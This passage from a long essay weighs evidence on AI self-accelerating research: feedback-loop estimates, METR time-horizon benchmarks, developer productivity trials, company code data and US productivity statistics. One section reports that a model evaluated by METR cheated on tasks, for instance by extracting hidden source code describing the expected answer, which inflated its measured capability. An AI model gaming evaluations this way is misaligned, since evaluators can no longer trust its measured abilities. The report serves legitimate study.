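returns to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of software efficiency.

If the product is above 1, AI progress would keep accelerating even if staff and chips stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

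One analysis measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In past data, doubling training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and the analysis assumes that doubling software efficiency does the same. If returns are 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, the loop sustains itself when each point makes research at least 15% more productive. A 4.5-point gain then roughly doubles effective research effort, which is enough to double efficiency again.

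Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have raised productivity more than ninefold. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

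This conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold and effort still triples, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the requirement falls to 7% a point, so the reported 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably been growing faster recently, which would lower the returns again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

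The 9% may also be too high because it ignores the cost of experiments, even if the staff are right about their own productivity. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers also account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort by less than 60%, or 3% per point. That falls short even on the most generous estimate of algorithmic progress.

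But an average over 16 points can understate the recent gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight points, each of those points brought a gain of 19%, well above the threshold. Something like this is possible, because studies from early 2025 found no clear gain from AI tools.

In a note published by METR (2026) in July, two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the paper's calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. That seems right. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that the loop has already taken off, but it is a poor guide to what will happen in 2028.

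Some of the best evidence against take-off comes from an experiment by METR, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars of computing, further spending achieved almost nothing. Human contributors, by contrast, kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results came from a single run on one small, heavily optimised program, and better agents might get much further.

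Forecasters have tended to consider a large acceleration unlikely but possible. In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%.

### Spurts, and loops that reach the economy

The loop could also sustain itself for a while and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. The other process still needs as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency can at most double. Some improvements also have limits of their own. If software uses chips at 50% of their theoretical speed, better software can at most double that speed.

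New algorithms may help only if computing power keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually stop getting anything from new algorithms. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies were planning large runs. If the stock of chips were fixed, AI researchers would have strong reason to look for methods that work well with less computing power.

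An acceleration could also stay within a few fields. AI might improve faster and faster at work whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but only at the usual pace elsewhere. The feedback loop requires only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one. If they are right, the people expecting AI research to take off and the economists expecting 4% growth could both be right, at least for a few years. But a narrow system might discover how to make AI learn quickly from experience, and the acceleration would then no longer be limited to a few fields.

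Better AI also earns money, which buys more chips and data to improve AI further. These economic loops add to the research loop, so the research loop doesn't have to reach a strength of 1 by itself. At 9% a point, its strength is a little under 0.6, and the economic loops would have to supply the rest. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

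Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include them in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and get a far more dramatic answer. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Halperin also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, and the two papers don't really contradict each other. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research, whereas Davidson and colleagues start from full automation of software research. An economist could accept every equation and still doubt the six-year figure by questioning whether the remaining tasks would be automated so quickly.

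Such forecasts may also be wrong about timing. The equation at the start of this section assumes that each software improvement helps research immediately, but developers have to train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time between generations rapidly shrinks towards zero. Suppose each generation of AI takes six months and improves efficiency by twice the factor of the one before, first 2, then 4, then 8. After two and a half years, efficiency has risen about 33,000-fold. This is much faster than exponential growth, but efficiency stays finite at every later date. Ord thinks people have neglected this kind of growth. It could matter as much as a true singularity for the decade after transformative AI, because a 33,000-fold improvement would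 itself be transformative.

Delays also make it harder to tell whether a laboratory's AI research has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a threshold much like Cunningham and colleagues' from a model in which feedback arrives late. In that model, a laboratory can cross the threshold while its progress is still slow, and one that triples its staff and chips every year can improve quickly without crossing it, even if its AI contributes little to research. The length of the delay determines how soon the two cases can be told apart. Even with no delay, returns of 1.2 and 0.8 gave 3.2-fold and 2.8-fold progress in the first year, a much smaller gap than the one between published estimates of a single year's algorithmic progress.

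## How much is AI speeding up research and software work now?

Whether AI research could keep speeding itself up depends partly on how much more productive AI already makes researchers. Anthropic's staff estimate a fourfold gain, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Software offers better evidence because most of the work leaves a record. Those records show far more code than before but only a modest rise in finished products. There is little sign yet that AI's help is speeding up AI progress.

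### Why a tenfold gain can become a 3.6-fold gain

Suppose AI makes 80% of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 8 hours for the faster part and 20 for the rest, or 28 hours in total. The whole job is therefore 100/28, or about 3.6 times, faster. In general,

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*),

where *s* is the share of the original time that AI affects and *k* is how many times faster that part becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

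| Share of time AI affects | That part becomes ten times faster | That part takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

*s* has to be a share of time, so some popular figures are misleading. The 80% in The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* is a share of code. If writing code took up 30% of an engineer's week, a machine that wrote all of it instantly would make the engineer only 1.4 times as productive.

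In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 programmers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' code output by less than 4%.

The rest of the job can also get slower. If AI produces so much code that checking it takes twice as long, the 20 hours in the example become 40, and the gain falls from 3.6 times to 2.1. Anthropic says human code review has become its constraint, and The Next Web reports that the company cites Amdahl's law.

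### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. An agent is a language model that can use tools and work through many steps. The LEAP forecasts used the horizon at an 80% success rate, but people usually quote the 50% figure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

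METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent tries every task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

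An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of one and a half to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies the figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, the figures are 4.9 hours and 49 minutes. So the horizon rose 2.4-fold at 50% and 1.4-fold at 80%. The margins of error are wide, and METR finds that the two success rates give similar trends over longer periods. Still, the 80% figure matters more to a manager who wants to hand over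 work without checking all of it.

The measured speed of progress depends on the tasks and the starting year. In January, METR (2026) published results from an enlarged set of tasks alongside the old results.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
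| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The new figure for the period since 2019 still uses old estimates for the earliest models. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Older models now looked weaker and newer ones stronger, so the trend became steeper. METR corrected another mistake in its calculations that March.

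### Why the top of the scale stopped working

To measure a horizon of 20 hours, METR needs many tasks of about that length, including some that the agent fails, but it has few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31, so the other times are estimates. The Decoder reports that only five tasks in the suite last 16 hours or more. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

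Cheating further complicated measurement in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts runs with cheating.

| How METR counts the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
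|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. Judging from other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

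Technologists extend the trend and expect agents that can do weeks or months of research. Economists object that doing well on a test isn't the same as doing a job, and METR largely agrees. METR's test tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and mostly have answers a program can score. The people it times are more like new hires than employees who know the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

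The trend is still good evidence that AI's abilities have grown quickly, and METR has found similar growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. But the trend doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development. The faster growth began in 2024, and coding agents became widely used only in 2025, so they can't have caused the initial change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that finding out requires evidence from inside the companies.

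### A trial that became hard to repeat

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The result also surprised the researchers, according to Fortune.

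People still cite this trial as evidence that AI slows programmers down, but it tested the tools available from February to June 2025. Its more durable finding is that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

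Both intervals include zero, so the second trial can be read as finding no reliable gain. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

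A trial can miss an AI speedup of almost any size if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take two hours with AI and 20 without. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial finds no effect. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, making the developer 2.8 times faster.

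That figure could itself be too high. Without AI, the developer might never have done the two 20-hour tasks, and if they weren't worth 20 hours, the figure overstates the time AI saved. METR also found that some developers chose different kinds of work once they had agents. Others left an agent running while they did something else, which made their time on each task hard to record.

Technologists can reasonably take the refusals as a sign that the tools have improved, and METR also thinks developers are probably faster than they were a year earlier. But the refusals show that developers like the tools, and the first trial found that people can like a tool that slows them down. Later surveys have the same weakness. VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* reports that technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI made their work 1.6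 to 2.1 times as valuable. The second trial suggests a gain, but its size is too uncertain to confirm one that large.

### One company that set out to double its output

Company records avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for review and then merge into the main version of a program.

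*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

But not all of that rise came from AI. He and colleagues estimated AI's effect by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. That leaves a further 1.43-fold rise across the company. AI may have caused some of that too, for example through automated review, but the comparison can't separate AI's effect from pressure to meet the target or anything else that affected everyone.

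Developers' output rose only about 12% when they first started using AI, and the gain grew with use. The average effect after adoption ranges from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and two methods designed for cases where developers start at different times give low figures that are not clearly different from zero. He et al. argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows over time. They are confident that AI raised output but less sure by how much.

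A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the number, for instance by splitting one change into several. That doesn't seem to have happened much, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But pull requests for bug fixes increased faster than those for new features, and the data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

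Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring. But this measure can miss faults that take months to appear, and nobody yet knows whether the company saved review time or will spend it later fixing faults. Spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold in nine months, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

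A technologist can point out that a company reached a target many people would have called hype. An economist can reply that it was an unusually easy case, with no limit on AI spending and plenty of recent code. The gain was 12% and not statistically significant in projects started before 2022, compared with 44% in newer ones. The researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. The study supports a substantial gain in favourable conditions, though probably smaller than the doubling, and it doesn't measure what the extra code was worth.

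### From lines of code to software that people use

Pull requests are still several steps from a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and measured their output at each step. It compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less likely. The table shows output about five to seven months after adoption for someone who uses all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

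| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because it includes commits from agents that work alone, which can't publish releases and are counted as contributing nothing to them. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%. Most of the 17-fold rise in lines of code is probably of little value, since agents tend to write verbose code.

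Developers may adopt new tools when they get busy, which could make a tool seem to increase output even if it didn't. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Developers made 23% more commits after adopting Docker, compared with 109% more after adopting AI agents that work alongside them, so busy periods can't explain most of the rise in commits. The estimate for releases is less certain because most developers had published none in the weeks before adoption and had to be excluded. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero.

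This is some of the best evidence for the economists' argument about bottlenecks. The researchers fitted a model in which every step combines code from the previous step with human work, and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy. But they fitted it only to autocomplete, adjusting two parameters to match five steps, and they call the model highly stylised.

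Agents did better than that model predicted. They increased the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than extra lines of code alone would have, apparently because they also take over some of the later steps. A technologist would therefore call the bottleneck temporary. The data show it moving towards the later steps, but they don't show how fast it will move or whether it will disappear.

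The two studies also differ on why the gains grow over time. The study by He and colleagues found that gains rise as a developer uses the tools more, but couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks declined and levelled off through two versions of Claude Opus, then jumped when Opus 4.5 came out. Practice alone wouldn't produce that pattern, so better models seem to be at least part of the explanation. If so, the gains could keep growing as quickly as the models improve.

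The gain shrinks again between the release of software and its use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together collected no more ratings in their first three months than before. New Android apps attracted about as many downloads as before, and new Chrome extensions attracted fewer. Either the extra apps are poor or people have no time to discover them.

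Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps aren't serving small groups of users better either, because the share of iPhone apps with at least ten ratings after three months fell from 21% to 14%. That conclusion seems too strong, because if the number of apps rises by more than half while that share falls by a third, the number of apps with at least ten ratings goes up. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is where AI laboratories would see most of their gains.

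### What the laboratories count

Outsiders can't observe most of the work inside AI companies, so they must rely on what the companies publish. According to a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (a category Anthropic labels AL4), up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

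The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is a large change in who does the work, but it doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% were a share of staff time, and the work Claude leads now took no staff time, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Both sides care more about the pace of progress, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of it.

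Anthropic has also measured research judgement, which may be harder to automate than programming. In a test reported by gentic.news, the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The same site traces the fourfold productivity gain to a March 2026 poll that asked 130 research staff about their output with Mythos Preview. Fourfold was the median answer. The poll had no comparison group, and METR's first trial is a good reason not to take such answers at face value.

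OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. The time saved could be large or small, depending on how long each intervention takes.

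In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam looked for an effect on the pace of AI progress. Naam thinks models have improved, but not at an increasing rate. For example, a company whose models gain 15 points on a test every year has much better models each year, but its progress isn't accelerating. Naam also interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

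Naam's comparison counts against the claim that AI has already made progress much faster. A technologist could answer that the effect will appear only once the laboratories have trained their next models, or that AI is already keeping progress from slowing as ideas get harder to find. Even so, the public evidence for now fits a moderate gain in research productivity better than a fourfold one.

### Two attempts at real research

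Kirgis and colleagues tested the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result.

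Technologists will focus on the large amount of time saved on engineering, which used to take up much of a researcher's day, while economists will notice that neither project produced finished research the authors would accept. The economists' reading fits these two cases better. But authors may be especially hard to please when somebody else answers their question, and we can learn very little from two attempts about how often agents would succeed. If agents succeeded half the time, they would still fail both attempts in a quarter of such studies.

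## How soon would economic statistics show an acceleration?

National statistics cover nearly all of the economy, while records from software companies cover only a small part. But growth varies so much from year to year that a lasting rise of half a percentage point could take decades to detect in national statistics. A rise of three points could be detectable within a year. So far, the American figures show a boom in spending on AI but no clear change in productivity growth.

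### What has grown so far

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy actually grew by about 1.1% in those three months. A chart published with Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) puts growth in the last quarter of 2025 at only 0.2%. Growth over the four quarters was about 2.2%, which is ordinary.

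Spending on AI explains part of the jump. In the first estimate, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7%, with information processing equipment up 37.4%, software 9.6% and research and development 7.5%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). An item's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP times its growth rate. If information processing equipment makes up 2 to 3% of GDP, it contributed 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points. Consumer spending rose only 3.8%, but it makes up about two-thirds of GDP, so it contributed about 2.5 points.

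The equipment's true contribution was smaller because much of it is imported. An imported chip counts as investment, but BEA subtracts it as an import, so buying it adds nothing to American GDP. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that imports of AI-related goods slowed growth and that data centres displaced home building, but Boston 25 News attributes the fall in housing investment to high mortgage rates. If Rainey is right, some data-centre spending replaced other construction instead of adding to it.

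A data centre counts as output when a company builds it, even if it is never put to good use, so we have to look at productivity to see whether AI is making the economy more efficient. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) splits earlier growth in output per hour into three parts.

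| Percentage points a year | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| From more capital per hour | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| From a more skilled workforce | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| From TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

TFP growth in 2025 was slightly below its average of 0.9% since 1987, so AI isn't needed to explain that year's figure. However, the 2025 estimate is preliminary, and the investment surge of 2026 came too late to affect it. In 2024, the latest year with detailed data, information processing equipment contributed only 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth, compared with 0.5 points a year in the 1990s.

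Businesses are also still adopting AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), reports that the share of firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Census Bureau's survey. Older Census figures aren't comparable because the bureau used to ask about AI used in producing goods or services and now asks about AI in any business function. Joining the two series would create a false jump. At the recent pace, half of firms would use AI by early 2031, when a productivity boom would begin under Goldman Sachs's rule of thumb. But the survey counts a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised around AI.

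### How long a rise takes to stand out

Productivity growth is noisy. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives output per hour for every year from 1987 to 2024. Growth averaged 2.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points. Averaging over several years reduces the noise, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of years. By the usual statistical standard, a rise stands out when it is twice as large as the remaining noise, which takes

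years needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ rise in growth)².

The third column of the table gives the number of years calculated from this formula. After that many years, a real rise has only about an even chance of having passed the test, because random variation can pull the average down. The last column gives the number of years needed for an 80% chance.

| Rise in yearly growth | Who expects something like it | Years to stand out | Years for an 80% chance |
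|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | Acemoglu | 1,700 | 3,500 |
| 0.5 points | Blanchard, as a minimum | 34 | 68 |
| 1 point | Reis, within his range | 8.5 | 17 |
| 1.5 points | Goldman Sachs | 4 | 8 |
| 3 points | Moll and Imas, at the top of their range | 1 | 2 |
| 13 points | Amodei, at the top of his range | 1 | 1 |

This is only a rough guide, because some of these forecasts are for TFP or GDP rather than output per hour. The estimate also depends on the period used. Without 2020–22, the standard deviation falls to 1.24 points and a half-point rise takes 25 years to stand out. With the yearly changes in *Changes in productivity and related data, business and nonfarm business sectors, 1948-2000*, the standard deviation is about 1.6 points and the same rise takes 42 years to stand out.

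The formula also treats every year as an independent draw around a fixed trend, but the trend moves. Growth in output per hour fell from 2.7% a year in 2000–07 to 1.5% in 2007–19 and recovered to 2.2% afterwards. AI didn't cause the fall, and the recovery is measured from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. If AI added half a point to annual growth, it would be hard to distinguish from another of these swings, however many years of data economists had.

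The recovery is weak evidence of any change. The 0.7-point difference between the last two periods is about one standard error, a typical size for a difference produced by chance alone. In FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, output per hour grew by 2.1% in 2023, 2.9% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Growth averaged 2.4% over these first three years after ChatGPT came out, but including 2022, when output per hour fell by 1.5%, brings the average below 1.5%.

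Recent figures also change after publication. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at an annual rate of 1.5%, and the agency now puts it at 2.2%. It raised its third-quarter figure from 3.4% to 4.3% within a month. Each revision is larger than the effect many economists expect from AI, although a revision to a single quarter changes the yearly average by less.

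Large effects stand out quickly, but by then they may be about to get much larger. Suppose AI adds a quarter of a percentage point to growth in the first year and its contribution doubles every year after that. At the end of year four, when AI is adding two points, the average rise so far is only 1.3 times its standard error. The average passes the test in year five, when AI adds four points. Two years later, AI adds 16 points and the economy is growing by about 18% a year. In this example, governments would get two years' notice of that growth from the statistics, less the months that agencies need to collect the data.

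A single year of very high growth wouldn't establish a lasting acceleration, either. A three-point rise would bring growth to about 5%. Since 1988 only 2020 has exceeded that, at 5.5%, partly because the pandemic put many lower-paid people out of work, which raised the average output of those still working. Growth was negative in 2022.

### When investment hides in the figures

A series could also stay flat even if AI is having an effect. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a major new technology first causes statistics to understate productivity and later to overstate it.

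A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For one year, five of them stop making units and redesign the business around AI. The redesign is a valuable investment, but statisticians don't count it as output, so measured output falls to 95 units and measured productivity falls by 5%. The next year, the five return to production, and the new methods let the 100 workers make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 16% that year, although the firm is only 10% more productive than it was before the redesign.

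Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American TFP would have been almost 16% higher by the end of 2017 if official statistics had included the uncounted investment that went with computers and software. The statistics already treat software and formal research as investment, so the uncounted part is mostly training, reorganisation and learning by trial and error.

Both camps can attribute flat productivity figures to this dip. Technologists can say that the payoff is coming, while economists can say that reorganisation is slow and expensive, as it was with electricity, and that the payoff may be modest. A dip does not prove that a payoff will follow, because firms that waste their employees' time on useless AI projects also produce one.

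But uncounted investment can't hide explosive growth for long, because the share of work that goes into it has to keep increasing to cancel out the rise in growth. Hiding half a point a year for a decade would require that share to rise by five percentage points, which is possible. Hiding 13 points a year for five years would take about 45% of all the work in the economy. The J-curve is therefore a good explanation for disappointing figures if Goldman Sachs's forecast is right, but a poor one if explosive growth has already begun.

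### Young workers as an early signal

Employment records can reveal effects that are too small to show up in national output. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, puts the gap at 19%. If these young workers make up 2% of all employees, a 19% gap is less than 0.4% of total employment, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the national figures.

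The researchers used payroll records, which let them compare workers within the same firm. A struggling firm may hire fewer people of every kind, and the comparison removes that effect. But it can't remove a shock that hits the exposed occupations in particular. For example, technology companies hired many programmers during the pandemic and then cut back, and programming is one of the occupations most exposed to AI.

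The gap is also relative, so it doesn't show how many jobs disappeared. If young people's employment falls by 10% in exposed jobs and rises by 11% in other jobs, the gap is 19%, but some of them may have gone into different work.

Danish records cast doubt on AI as the cause. Karger and colleagues report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers, but that it wasn't strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If firms hired fewer beginners because of their own use of AI, adopters should have cut back more than other firms.

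That comparison identifies the effect of a firm's own adoption, but it misses effects that spread between firms. If clients start using AI to write their own advertisements, an agency that doesn't use AI will lose work and stop hiring, yet the Danish comparison will count it as unaffected. Employers might also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. Surveys of adoption can miss employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone, which would blur the difference between the two groups of firms.

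The two results can both be right, because the American study shows that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind, while the Danish one makes it less likely that their own employers' use of AI is the main reason. Karger and colleagues cite two further studies that point to limited effects so far. One finds that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged since late 2022 but wages there have not fallen. The other finds that the mix of occupations has been broadly stable. The Tribune reported that American layoffs were little changed in September 2026, at 1.6 million.

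None of these studies measures economic growth. A firm that replaces a junior employee with equally productive, only slightly cheaper software greatly affects that employee but adds little to output.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed checking several statistics for signs of an approaching growth explosion. He derived these signs from a model in which computers and software can replace other inputs so easily that growth keeps accelerating. In the model, firms build up capital faster and faster, more of that capital is information technology, and its owners receive a growing share of income. Wages also rise faster, despite labour's shrinking share of income, because each worker has more machines to work with.

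Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. The table below applies the same logic to more recent figures from BLS and The Tribune.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Earlier | Recently | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP grows faster | 1.3% a year in 2000–07 | 1.0% a year in 2019–25 | No |
| Capital grows faster | 4.7% a year in 1990–2000 | 2.7% in 2025 | No |
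| Capital grows faster than output | By 0.7 points a year in 1990–2007 | Slightly slower than output in 2019–25 | No |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Software capital grew 13.9% a year in 1990–2000 | 9.6% in 2024, against 2.7% for all capital | Yes, but more slowly than before |
| Capital's share of income rises | – | Labour's share is 53%, the lowest since 1947 | Yes |
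| Wages grow faster | About 2.5% a year after inflation in the 1960s | 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | No |

The fall in labour's share is the most striking of these, but it is ambiguous evidence because market power, trade or a good year for profits could also lower it.

Some of the other answers may soon change. If investment in computing equipment keeps growing at close to 37% a year, capital will grow faster and information technology will make up more of it. An investment bubble would have the same two effects, so they would be much stronger evidence of an acceleration if TFP and wages also grew faster.

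A more basic weakness is that the tests assume the acceleration will build gradually. They measure how easily the machines of the past few decades replaced workers, so if AI that can do most jobs arrives in 2030, figures from 2025 will have given little warning of it.

### What investors seem to expect

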